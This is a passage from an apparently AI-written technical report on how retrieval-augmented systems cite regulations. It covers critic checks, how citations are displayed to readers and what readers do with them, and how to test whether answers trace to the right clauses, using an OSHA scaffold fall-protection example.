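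The recall figure makes the critic look safer than it is. The researchers sampled equal numbers of claims from each of the four labels, so about three quarters of the sample had a flag. Only one set of counts fits the published rates. The critic flagged 96 of the 131 claims, 77 of them correctly, and passed 35, of which 11 (nearly a third) were not properly supported. In an ordinary answer, the critic might pass eight claims out of ten. At the same rates, the two flags would catch about 1.6 poorly supported claims and about 2.5 would get through, for a recall of about 39%.

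The figure for any given system could be better or worse, because 35 claims is a small number and the questions were about contracts and case law as well as statutes. The two annotators were also collaborators on the project. They judged the claims as the critic had divided them, so the test can't show how often the critic missed a claim. Still, a builder should not present an unflagged claim to readers as verified.

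Claims that something is absent were particularly difficult. In the paper's example, the question was whether a contract covers ownership of intellectual property. The draft answer was no, with a citation to a clause on sharing revenue, and the critic rightly flagged it. No single clause can show that a contract or a regulation omits something. This matters for compliance because "no rule requires it" is a common and welcome answer. The crew's "no" is safer than most, since 500(a)(2)(i) and 451(g)(1) support it directly. Where no such clause exists, the system should report what it searched and that it found no requirement, without a citation that appears to prove the absence.

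### Rewriting or declining

When a check fails, the system can rewrite the answer, remove the claim or decline to answer. Qian and colleagues tried a strict rule for rewriting in an earlier version of GANDR, which released a draft only if the critic approved at least 95% of its claims. Strict accuracy fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. The critic was not reliable enough for that threshold, so almost every draft went back for rewriting, and the answers got worse with each round. The system marked 92.7% of its runs as failed, but the 48.1% also counts the final text of those runs, so the drop reflects damage from rewriting, not a large number of refusals.

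Shanivendra (2026), in *Citation-Enforced RAG for Fiscal Document Intelligence*, describes a system that answers questions about US tax documents and can decline at two points. Before writing, it measures how similar the best passage is to the question and declines if the score falls below a threshold. After it drafts an answer, a program checks that every paragraph has a citation with a document, a page range and a passage identifier. If a citation is missing or malformed, a 3-billion-parameter model rewrites the answer under firmer instructions, and after several failures the system declines.

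The collection had 298 documents from the federal tax agency and the tax authorities of California and New York. On 55 questions, every released answer had correctly formatted citations. A human reviewer found that the cited text fully supported the claims in 94.5% of cases and that 1.8% of cases had unsupported claims. When the documents held no answer, the system correctly declined 88.0% of the time.

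These figures are encouraging for such a small model but hard to interpret. The 94.5% equals 52 out of 55, yet the system declined some of the 55 questions and so had no citations to judge for them. One person did the reviewing, and the study has no comparison with the same system without enforcement, so it can't show how much the enforcement contributed.

Both refusal rules would also miss the crew's problem, because the 6-foot rule closely resembles the question and a paragraph that cites it in the proper format would pass. Requiring a citation everywhere may encourage a model to attach a doubtful one, because honestly leaving a citation out counts as a failure and including a poor one does not.

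The response should therefore depend on how reliable the check is. When a program reports that an identifier doesn't resolve or a quotation doesn't match, it is almost certainly right, so the system can have the model retry automatically and decline after two or three attempts. A critic's flags are wrong about one time in five, and GANDR's results show that forcing rewrites on them does more harm than good. It is better to keep a flagged claim out of the conclusion until a person or a second check confirms it, or to release it with the flag visible.

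Rewording the answer cannot fix a missing exception, because the model has not read that clause. The system should fetch the exception, add it to the list and rewrite the answer from the beginning.

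## Showing citations to readers, and what readers do with them

An answer can pass all the system's checks and still be wrong for the reader, because the system can't inspect the building site and its critic misses some errors. The reader makes the final check, and the interface affects how much work that takes. In experiments, most readers did very little checking.

### What to put beside the answer

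A system must first choose whether to link to a clause or print its text. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) compared how nine chat systems displayed their references in July 2025. All nine put a marker inside the answer, eight gave a clickable web address, and seven showed a preview when the mouse rested on the marker. Links keep an answer short, but a bare number doesn't show what the source contains, and a reader who follows a link to section 451 still has to find paragraph (g)(1) on a long page. Most clauses, unlike web articles, are short enough to print beside the claim. Hover previews are a compromise, but they don't work on phones, which site managers are likely to be using.

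When the whole clause is on the screen, highlighting can direct readers to the few words that decide the question, as with the sub-sentence citations described earlier. But they may read only the highlighted words. Highlighting "6 feet or more" in 501(b)(1) is accurate and would still mislead the crew.

Readers therefore also need to see the text around the clause and its exceptions. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) includes interviews with four lawyers about how they review another lawyer's work. One compares the answer with the contract sentence by sentence. Another counts the exceptions, so if the contract has five, the answer should include all five. A third clicks through the citations and then looks for anything the answer missed elsewhere in the contract. A display that shows only the supporting clause serves the first lawyer, but the other two need a list of the exceptions the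 system considered and the clauses it set aside, with reasons.

The edition and the effective date take one line, and the record already contains them. They matter most when the edition is old.

Marks on weakly supported claims are harder to get right. Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026), in *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, built a prototype for lawyers who check AI summaries of sworn testimony. It rates each citation separately for accuracy, coverage and sufficiency. In their example, a summary mentions a life insurance policy worth $10 million. The transcript gives the amount but doesn't say that the policy was life insurance, so the prototype rates the citation as accurate but insufficient. That distinction would save lawyers time if it were reliable. But a language model produces the ratings, and GANDR's critic often confused labels of this kind, so a single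 mark such as "not confirmed" is safer. The other claims should not get a green tick.

When the search finds nothing, the screen should show that and list what the system searched. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (Ali, Rodríguez Velázquez and colleagues, 2026) describes a personnel-policy tool at a technology company that does part of this by showing only search results when it lacks the content for an answer.

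General warnings are less useful. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 Americans for Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces public-service advertising. Respondents marked the phrases they liked or disliked in sample notices. "Verify the results" drew about four favorable marks for every unfavorable one, while "AI can make mistakes" drew about 1.5. Some respondents also wanted to know how to check. A useful notice for the crew would name the specific check: "Confirm that the platform is not formwork."

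### The scaffold answer on the screen

Together, these choices give the site manager something like the following example. It keeps the 2009 edition from the earlier record to show how a date warning would look.

| Part of the screen | Content |
|---|---|
| Answer | No. Under the federal rules, the employer need not provide fall protection on a scaffold 8 feet up. |
| First clause | "Scaffolds have their own fall-protection rules." Below it, 29 CFR 1926.500(a)(2)(i) with its lead-in, and "employees working on scaffolds" highlighted |
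| Second clause | "Protection is required only above 10 feet." Below it, 29 CFR 1926.451(g)(1) in full, with "more than 10 feet" highlighted |
| Rule set aside | The 6-foot rule in 501(b)(1) does not cover this crew, because 500(a)(2)(i) excludes work on scaffolds. |
| Facts assumed | The platform is a scaffold. It is not formwork or an aerial lift, and nobody is putting it up or taking it down. (Button: "One of these is wrong") |
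| Edition | Text of July 1, 2009. This edition is old: check amendments from August 9, 2010 onward. Link to the official PDF |
| Not settled | A state plan may set a lower threshold. Which state is the site in? |

No amount of reading 451(g)(1) will reveal that the platform is formwork, so the row of facts needs a button for objections.

### Whether sources help people reject wrong answers

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) directly tested how sources affect overreliance, the acceptance of wrong answers. In the study, 308 US adults each answered eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right, and prepared Theta's answers in advance so that half were wrong.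 Each answer appeared alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as Theta.

| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

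Without any help, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, as would be expected with questions chosen to be difficult. Sources alone raised agreement by 6 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 10 points when it was wrong. Explanations raised agreement in both cases.

Systems that answer questions about regulations nearly always give both an explanation and sources. With both (last row), people accepted 76.9% of the wrong answers, barely fewer than the 78.2% they accepted with neither. The explanation made people accept more wrong answers, and the sources roughly cancelled that effect.

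Explanations may still be worth showing. If a system is right nine times in ten and readers behave as they did in this experiment, adding an explanation to the sources would lead them to accept about six more right answers and about one more wrong answer per hundred questions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are, since one wrong answer that leaves a crew unprotected could easily outweigh six right ones.

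People agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanations contradicted themselves (69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanations were consistent). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained an inconsistency. The one about Brazil, for example, gave its population as about 213 million, roughly half the figure of about 430 million it gave for the continent. Most people could notice such a conflict without knowing the subject. An answer that prints the 6-foot rule beside the 10-foot rule creates a similar visible conflict, which is another reason to show the rule that the system set aside.

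Sources made people more confident in their final answers even when Theta was wrong (5.43 on a seven-point scale, against 4.92 without sources), although 68.2% of those final answers were wrong. After a wrong answer alone, 65.3% of people said they would ask a follow-up question, compared with 25.6% after a wrong answer with an explanation and sources. This drop matters in compliance work, where follow-up questions often bring out a missing fact.

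When Theta was wrong, opening a source helped, but most people who did so still got the wrong answer. They were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% for people without sources. Some of this difference may come from who chose to click, since careful people click more and probably think more. People who opened a source also spent about twice as long on the question.

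### Trust in citations that nobody opens

The sources in that experiment were all real and relevant, and their information was mostly accurate. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) also tested randomly chosen citations. In the study, 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some people saw no citations, some saw one, and some saw five. For part of the group, the citations were web addresses that the program had picked at random from other people's questions.

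Relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and one citation raised it as much as five. With random citations the gain was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13. The paper's summary says that trust rose even with random citations, but a gain of 0.13 is hard to distinguish from zero when the two estimates behind it each have a standard error of about 0.09. The analysis also treats 3,040 ratings from 303 people as independent, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Irrelevant citations probably raise trust a little, but much less than relevant ones do.

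A more worrying finding for system builders is that people who hovered over a random citation, and so could see an address unrelated to their question, did not trust the chatbot noticeably less afterward. These readers weren't going to act on the answers, however, so the result may not hold for readers who are.

Trust was lower for answers whose citations people had checked, either because checking lowered trust or because doubt led people to check. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found the same pattern. Participants who trusted the AI less used the underlying evidence more (a correlation of −0.29), and one explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." So the people who read the sources are largely those who were already suspicious. A fluent answer with an official-looking CFR reference gives readers little reason for suspicion. *Trust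 Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions, which include questions about regulations.

The results of Kim's and Ding's teams can be reconciled by distinguishing citations that people only see from those they open and read. Readers take an unopened citation as a sign of reliability, so it raises their confidence whether or not that confidence is warranted. An opened citation gives them evidence, which can correct a wrong answer if it is relevant and contains the correction. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier experiments that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when the support is weak.

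Regulations add a case that neither experiment covers, in which the cited clause appears to support a wrong answer. If the system wrongly applies 501(b)(1) to the crew, a diligent manager who opens the clause will find the same 6-foot threshold there. Theta's wrong answers came with sources that tended to contradict them, so reading the sources could help. Here, reading the clause reinforces the error unless the screen also shows the exception.

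### How often readers look

Several teams have measured checking, in ways that are not directly comparable.

| Study | Readers | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 308 US adults online | Answers with at least one source opened | 25.8% |
| Ding and colleagues | 197 US or other online recruits who saw citations | Answers with a citation hovered over | 9.8% |
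| Ouyang and Narechania | 12 undergraduates, nine chat systems | Hovering and clicking | Below 25% on every system |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 employees | Own account of clicking sources | 52% never or rarely |
| Kelley and colleagues | 890 US adults | Own account of checking AI output | 75% at least sometimes |

The undergraduates were explicitly told to judge how accurate each answer was, but they still seldom opened the references. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction scores were mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. Twelve students at one university are too few to rank the systems, but the low rates agree with those from the larger experiments.

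The employees used the personnel-policy tool at work, so they are the closest match to people who ask about compliance rules. However, the 52% figure represents 13 people and is based on what they remembered doing. In longer follow-up interviews, employees said they built trust by checking sources, comparing the new tool with the old one, and asking colleagues or the personnel department.

The survey gives the highest figure, 75%, but this is a share of the 890 people who gave a usable reply to an open question, not of all 1,503 respondents, and it counts anyone who checks at least sometimes. Only 13% said that they always check. The other figures are mostly shares of answers, which can be much lower because a person who checks one answer in ten still counts as checking sometimes. In the study by Ding's team, 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one, but they checked fewer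 than one answer in ten. In the survey, a quarter described checking by comparing the answer with other sources, often through a search engine, which a count of clicks would miss.

The errors people catch depend on why they check as well as how often. About 11% of people in the survey said they check when a result seems suspicious or contradicts what they know. Others check when the matter is important, or because their employer requires it. Those who don't check often gave speed as the reason, and one wrote, "I don't check the results because I'm using AI to be quick." People who check only when they are suspicious will miss wrong answers that seem plausible, such as the 6-foot answer, which looks familiar to a manager who knows subpart M.

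People also check more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study by Kim's team, 16 participants thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and their click rate was 63.8%. A builder who watches a few colleagues try a new system will probably overestimate how carefully its users will read.

If readers leave three out of four answers unchecked, the words "more than 10 feet" and the exclusion of scaffolds should be visible without a click. The rest, such as the official PDF and the amendment history, can go behind a link.

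### Displays that do more of the work

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes a display meant to let readers check answers about scientific papers more easily than by opening and searching the sources. Clicking a sentence splits it into separate claims. Each claim has a bar showing how many excerpts from the sources support or contradict it, and each excerpt links to its passage in the paper. If an excerpt relies on another paper, the reader can expand it to see what that paper found.

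Fifteen graduate and medical students used this display for one task and a tool for chatting with papers for another. In each task, they had ten minutes to review the evidence for a claim, then rewrote the claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with the new display and 2.87 with the other tool. Participants opened a median of 20 excerpts, and 12 of the 15 followed at least one source to the source behind it. Readers of regulations need to follow cross-references in the same way.

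The students were assigned only to examine evidence, so the result is an upper limit on how much a display can help a willing reader. The researchers also prepared some of the material by hand, and their pipeline was too slow for a live system.

*PaperTrail* gives some evidence of how people use citations when checking them isn't their main task. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two AI-written drafts about Mars exploration with the help of a question-answering system. For one draft, the system displayed the passage behind each citation. For the other, it broke the answers and the papers into claims, then marked claims in the answer that lacked support and claims in the papers that the answer had left out. Marking omitted claims is close to what a compliance reader needs, because an answer about a regulation may leave out an exception.

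Trust in the AI fell from 4.22 with ordinary citations to 3.68 with PaperTrail on a seven-point scale, but participants edited the drafts about as much. On a measure where 1 means the participant left the draft unchanged, the average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use (4.48 against 5.05). The extra information made them more doubtful, but they did not act on that doubt in about 20 minutes per task. The editing measure counts how much text people changed, whether or not they fixed real errors, so a few good corrections would barely affect it. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, mostly for hurrying or entering nonsense, so the remaining 26 were the more conscientious participants.

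A display can also check claims for the reader. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) linked figures in a chatbot's report on an online shop to the calculations behind them. In the second of two experiments, published in November 2026, 90 people rated the accuracy of ten statements, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3. They saw the statements alone, with program code, or with the linked calculation.

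| What came with the statement | Rating of correct statements | Rating of wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Program code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Linked calculation | 2.79 | −2.17 |

This result separates right from wrong more cleanly than any other in the field, but the design explains much of that. Readers did not have to open the panel with the calculation, and the display had marked each wrong figure in red. The experiment therefore shows that people believe a correct warning, but not that they would find the error without one. Two of the errors came from a missing filter. In one, the statement attributed a share for all age groups to people aged 45 to 70. This is the same kind of mistake as applying the 6-foot rule without its exclusion, and few readers would spot it unaided.

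Red marks are therefore useful for checks a program can make exactly, but not for a critic's opinions. The high rating for correct statements also carries a risk, because readers who see some claims in red will probably assume the others have been verified, including wrong ones the checker missed.

Making the reader work out the answer seems to be a poor substitute. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice that carried a permanent disclaimer, highlighted uncertain words, or implied the answer without stating it. According to the summary in the PaperTrail paper, the disclaimer could help. The other two reduced overreliance but often took more time, and did not reliably improve people's judgment of when to rely on the advice. A site manager asking about the crew would mostly be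 annoyed by a system that implied "no" without saying it.

### Lawyers, compliance staff and safety officers

Very little of this evidence comes from people who read rules for a living. The largest experiments used online recruits and general-knowledge questions, and none of them tested safety officers or compliance staff with cited clauses. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of legal AI, notes that the tools change faster than evaluations appear, and that existing evaluations measure different tasks. Farzi and colleagues did not test their deposition prototype on users, but they cite a 2021 experiment by Norkute and colleagues in which highlighting the source text raised legal experts' trust and cut their editing time. Faster editing isn't evidence of fewer errors, and PaperTrail shows that people's trust in an answer doesn't always match how carefully they edit it.

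Court records suggest that people with legal training do not always check citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. People representing themselves filed some of these, but anyone who had looked up the cited case before filing would have found that it did not exist.

The best result so far comes from a controlled study with 66 law students in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The paper's assistant is designed for courts that review default judgments, which a plaintiff can win when the other side never responds. It evaluates the case against each legal requirement in turn and gives a recommendation with citations to the documents. It reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%, with the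 largest gains on requirements that called for a long search through the documents. The study compared it with students working without AI, so it can't separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations.

The design of that task may matter as much as the citations. The reviewers had to check the work, and the assistant split the checking into questions they could each settle by looking in one place. A regulatory system can do the same by asking the site manager to confirm each assumed fact before it gives the answer. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing, and *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that they may reduce overreliance but require more effort. A few extra taps are reasonable for a question about working at height, though they would be too much for every question about paperwork.

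## Testing whether a system's answers are traceable

Readers open few sources, so most of a system's errors will affect decisions unless a tester finds them first. Whoever accepts the system therefore needs to know how often it cites a wrong clause and how often it misses a governing one. Published scores are a poor substitute for testing this. Many test sets leave out the questions where wrong answers do the most harm, and one common score for regulatory answers hardly changes when the model has no regulations to read.

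### Collecting the questions

Questions sent to regulators are useful for testing because each one comes with an official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 fire-safety questions from a South Korean government portal, where National Fire Agency officers reply and cite the provisions they rely on. A search program proposed matching clauses for each citation, and the researchers checked every match by hand. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes 2,138 questions from the public answer pages of the EU's banking and securities regulators.

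OSHA's interpretation letters could serve the same purpose for the construction rules. The letters on ladder jack scaffolds and on formwork each contain a real question and a ruling. The tester has to remove these letters from the collection during the test, or the system may find the question with its answer attached. Someone also has to confirm that each ruling still holds.

An official reply cites the clauses the officer needed to make the point, which may not be every governing clause, so experts have to complete the list. Ju and Lee did this for RegOps-Bench with written rules. For example, the list for any question about a sanction must include the provisions on settling accounts and on disqualification, and a program adds them if they are missing. Written rules keep the lists consistent but can make them too long, as some practitioners complained. Sorting clauses into required and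 allowed is a simple remedy. For the crew on the 8-foot scaffold, 500(a)(2)(i) and 451(g)(1) are required, while 501(b)(1) is allowed if the answer presents it as the rule that does not apply. Only required clauses then count toward recall, while both kinds count as correct for precision. Before scoring, the experts should also review each clause that a tested system cited and their list lacks, because they will have forgotten a few.

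Questions that involve exceptions work best in pairs that differ in one fact. For example, whether a crew working 8 feet up needs fall protection depends on whether they are on a scaffold or a formwork platform, because different clauses apply and give opposite answers. A system that gives the same answer for both is relying on height alone.

Testers can also ask the same question about an amended rule twice, with a different date each time. Employers had until September 2, 1997 to comply with 451(g)(2), so the correct answer for March of that year differs from the one for October. *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) includes a question on a Chinese municipal guideline that expired in May 2025, after which a separate document from 2024 applied.

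### Questions the collection cannot answer

In almost all legal test sets, the right answer is among the candidates, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), so a system isn't penalized for always answering. *FDARxBench* (2026), a set of more than 17,000 questions on US drug labels, includes questions that a system should refuse, but lacks naturally ambiguous or partly answerable ones.

Chae's team produced unanswerable questions in bulk from pairs of linked clauses in which the first leaves a detail to the second, such as a fire-safety decree that relies on the building code's definition of floor area. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions meant to require both clauses. The researchers discarded 1,076 questions that could be answered from the first clause alone and 58 that could not be answered even from both, leaving 3,395. They then asked each remaining question with no clauses, with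 only the first, and with both.

When the models had only the first clause, the right choice was "cannot be determined", which the prompt offered and explained. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B chose it 54.4% of the time and GPT-4o 72.1%. With both clauses, they answered 86.1% and 85.2% correctly, so a test that always supplies the right clauses would have rated them about equal. Extra training on legal text made two Qwen models more accurate when they had both clauses or none, but less likely to decline when one was missing. A buyer offered a model "trained on law" should therefore ask for a test with a clause missing.

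Newer models may decline more reliably, but the method still works. In the crew example, the tester removes 500(a)(2)(i) from the collection and checks whether the system reports two conflicting rules or picks one. The test set should also include questions that the collection doesn't cover and questions that it covers only partly, such as the crew's question asked without naming the state.

The tester should fix the questions and the expected clauses before seeing any system's output and keep them away from the vendor.

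### Which figure answers which condition

| Condition | Figure | Who or what measures it |
|---|---|---|
| The citation points to a real clause | Share of citations that resolve | A program, on every answer |
| The clause supports the claim | Share of cited claims that the clause establishes | A person who knows the rules, on a sample |
| The clause is in force and applies | Citation precision, reported separately for questions on exceptions and amendments | A program, using the experts' list |
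| No governing clause is missing | Full coverage for retrieval, and the share of answers that cite every required clause | A program, using the experts' list |

Two more figures measure abstention: the share of unanswerable questions that the system declined and the share of answerable ones that it declined. They need to be read together, because a system that refuses every question gets a perfect score on the first. Strict accuracy, the measure used to test GANDR, checks only the conclusion and whether citations resolve, so it does not test the last three rows of the table.

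Evaluations should report false citations and missed clauses separately, because either error can produce the same F1. An answer to the crew that cites only 451(g)(1) has an F1 of two thirds. An answer that cites both required clauses and two irrelevant ones on planking has the same F1, with a precision of one half and a recall of 1. A site manager who opens the planking clauses will see that they are irrelevant, but one who reads the first answer can't tell from it that the exception is missing.

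An average score can also hide how answers fail. Wang and colleagues compared their own commercial product, DeepKnown, with Google's Gemini File Search on 200 questions about Chinese administrative rules, using about 73,000 documents. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's service scored 88.1. Google's service got zero on 15 questions. Six of those replies were empty, two had no citation, and seven had citations but were wrong. The seven wrong replies with citations cited an average of 13 documents each. One gave a district's allowance for new doctoral graduates as 80,000 yuan, when the rule sets it at 200,000. An empty reply wastes about a minute of the user's time, but someone may use a wrong allowance in an application because it came with a citation.

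The score of 97.7 does not show that DeepKnown's citations are correct. A program checked only that each answer had a citation, and the language model that graded the answers received their text without the separate citation fields. The 200 test questions came from the 420 answerable ones in a set of 460, so none required a full refusal.

### RePASs and the model that read nothing

Expert lists are expensive, which makes a score that needs none attractive. Gokhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RIRAG*, the current version of their paper on the Abu Dhabi financial rules, define such a score, RePASs. It compares the answer with the retrieved passages sentence by sentence, using entailment models, and has three parts:

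- Entailment (E): for each answer sentence, the highest probability that some passage sentence establishes it, averaged over the answer.
- Contradiction (C): the same calculation with the probability that a passage sentence contradicts it.
- Obligation coverage (O): the share of duties in the passages that some answer sentence entails with a probability above 0.7.

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

Adding 1 and dividing by 3 puts the result between 0 and 1. Suppose the passages for the crew are the 6-foot rule, the scaffold exception and the 10-foot rule, and that together they contain two duties. The correct reply has two sentences, one saying there is no duty at 8 feet and one stating the 10-foot rule. The probabilities below are invented but plausible.

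| | Correct reply | Both duties copied out word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (0.40 + 0.90) / 2 = 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Contradiction | (0.70 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Obligation coverage | 1/2 | 2/2 |
| RePASs | (0.65 − 0.40 + 0.50 + 1) / 3 = 0.58 | (0.98 − 0.10 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.96 |

The correct reply loses points because no single sentence establishes its claim of "no duty at 8 feet", the 6-foot rule seems to contradict that claim, and the reply leaves out a duty that does not apply. The copied text doesn't answer the question.

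A competition on the Abu Dhabi rules showed the same weakness. Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024, *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*) deliberately submitted answers that only strung together the duties found in the retrieved passages. These answers scored 0.947, above the 0.859 that the first version of Gokhan's paper reported for expert answers. Two other teams scored about 0.97. Chasandras's team scored 0.639 with its best readable answers, which a model wrote and revised.

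In the more revealing control, Deußer and colleagues gave Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, the same questions and prompt without the passages, then scored its answers against those passages. The last row of the table gives Gokhan's current figures for expert answers, which come from a different set of questions.

| Answers | Entailment | Contradiction | Obligation coverage | RePASs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
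| Qwen2.5 without passages | 0.883 | 0.081 | 0.169 | 0.657 |
| Qwen2.5 with retrieval | 0.894 | 0.189 | 0.301 | 0.668 |
| Experts | 0.764 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 0.810 |

The answers written without passages cited nothing, misstated obligations and left out binding conditions, yet they scored within 0.011 of the full system. A second model, Teuken, showed the same gap (0.662 against 0.673).

The score's components explain the result. Without passages, the model wrote general regulatory prose. Entailment barely changed, because it uses the best match anywhere in the passages and a vague sentence nearly always finds some support. Coverage fell by 0.132, as it should, which lowered the score by 0.044 after division by 3. But contradiction also fell, by 0.108, because a sentence that states no threshold has little that could conflict with the passages. That raised the score by 0.036. An answer with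 an entailment of 0.9, a contradiction of 0.1 and no coverage would still score 0.6. The experts made specific claims, and their answers scored four times as high on contradiction as those the model wrote without passages.

Deußer's team ran the control on 132 questions and the full system on 150, so the exact gap is uncertain, but it is surprisingly small. They conclude that RePASs should not be used alone to rank systems. Obligation coverage was the only component that clearly separated the two settings, and the copying trick makes that component unreliable too.

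### Public test sets: ObliQA and ObliQA-MP

A vendor may report results on ObliQA, a set of questions that Gokhan's team had GPT-4 write from the Abu Dhabi rules. For questions that need several passages, the team grouped the rules under 69 topics and drew passages at random within a group. A small entailment model then removed passages that did not fit their question. Experts from the regulator reviewed 991 questions and rated 87% of the 1,847 attached passages relevant, 9% indirectly relevant, and 3.5% irrelevant. They judged only the passages attached to each question, so a buyer can learn little from these ratings about missing governing passages.

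The published training and test questions also share source documents. An encoder may therefore have seen the passage that answers a test question during training, so its score can overstate how well it would handle new rules. Deußer's team made a new split, with 32 documents for training, 6 for validation and 2 for testing, and then searched it for remaining overlap. Comparing meanings flagged 139 pairs of similar questions, but these concerned separate duties with similar wording. Scores on the original and new splits are not comparable, so a buyer should ask which one a vendor used. Similarly, if the vendor tuned the search on questions about subpart L, an in-house test needs questions about other subparts.

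Gokhan and Briscoe (2025), in *Grounded Answers from Multi-Passage Regulations*, built a harder set, ObliQA-MP, from questions with several passages. They had GPT-4.1 label 31,037 question–passage pairs. It labeled 14% directly connected, 66% indirectly connected and 20% not connected, though all had passed the earlier entailment check. They kept the 2,976 questions with at least one directly connected passage and one other connected passage. Recall@10 for keyword search with the original team's method fell from 0.761 on ObliQA to 0.561 on ObliQA-MP. The best method Gokhan and Briscoe tried, which combined word overlap, search scores and links between passages, reached 0.640 on ObliQA-MP.

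The model's labels are hard to reconcile with the experts', who found only 3.5% of passages irrelevant. GPT-4.1 labeled different pairs, which may have been worse, but it may also be stricter than a compliance expert. No expert has checked its labels. Gokhan and Briscoe also did not assess whether each question's passages are enough for a complete answer. ObliQA-MP is therefore useful for comparing search methods but cannot show that a system finds every governing clause.

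### When better retrieval does not improve answers

Retrieval scores can't replace a test of the answers themselves. Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, built a question-answering system on AGORA, a collection of 947 AI policy documents from many jurisdictions. They trained the search on labeled examples and trained the writing model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral, on human preferences between pairs of answers. Training raised the mean reciprocal rank on 50 test searches from 0.642 to as much as 0.748, but the system's answers to 300 questions drawn from expert policy commentary did not improve.

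| System | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mistral without retrieval | 0.581 |
| Mistral with the untrained search | 0.605 |
| Mistral with the trained search | 0.580 |
| Preference-trained Mistral with the untrained search | 0.601 |
| Preference-trained Mistral with the trained search | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.4 without retrieval or web search | 0.777 |

With 300 questions, chance can move a figure near 0.6 by about 0.03 in either direction, so most of the Mistral systems are indistinguishable. The study found no measurable gain from better retrieval, but it did not show that better retrieval did harm. Retrieval also improved only at the top of the list, while the share of relevant passages in the top 20 fell from 0.585 to about 0.5.

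Errors in individual answers are more instructive. Some questions were about policies too recent to be in the collection, so the search returned related but older documents, and the model answered confidently from them. For other questions, the search returned similarly worded passages from the wrong country. Fixing these problems requires the jurisdiction filter and the sufficiency check described earlier, not a better search for similar text. The test also did not label questions without a source in the collection as unanswerable. If it had, a refusal would have counted as a success.

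GPT-5.4, which leads, is a much larger model, and the researchers did not test it with retrieval. Its result is still a useful baseline for buyers. If a strong model without documents answers more accurately than the system on offer, the reason to buy the system is its citations, so those need to be correct.

### What model judges miss

Grading hundreds of answers by hand is slow, so most of these studies used language models as judges. *ragR* (2026) compared human scores with those from RAGAS, the grading method that Mathur's team followed. Averaged over 30 questions, the two typically differed by less than 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the pattern of errors suggested much larger gaps on some questions. A model judge may therefore be good enough for comparing averages but still misgrade individual answers.

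Judging relevance seems harder. In a 2025 contest run by the US standards institute NIST, five groups submitted 36 sets of automated relevance judgments. The best agreed with human assessors at a rate of only 0.30 to 0.34, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

For traceability, the most serious weakness of judge models is that they reward citations too readily. Rakhmasari and colleagues trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 on EU financial questions and tested them on 100 new ones. Three judge models gave their highest marks to the version trained by imitating good answers. A rule-based program that compared citations with those in the official answers gave the same version the lowest citation F1. That version produced three times as many citations, most of them unsupported. Official answers may omit some valid clauses, so the program's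 scores were probably too low, but the judges had no way to detect invented citations.

Programs should therefore check citations against the record and the experts' list, and a model judge should grade only what programs can't check, mainly whether the cited clauses support the answer and whether its conclusion is correct. A person then needs to regrade a sample that includes answers the judge passed, because GANDR's critic passed some answers that contained errors.

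### How many questions are enough

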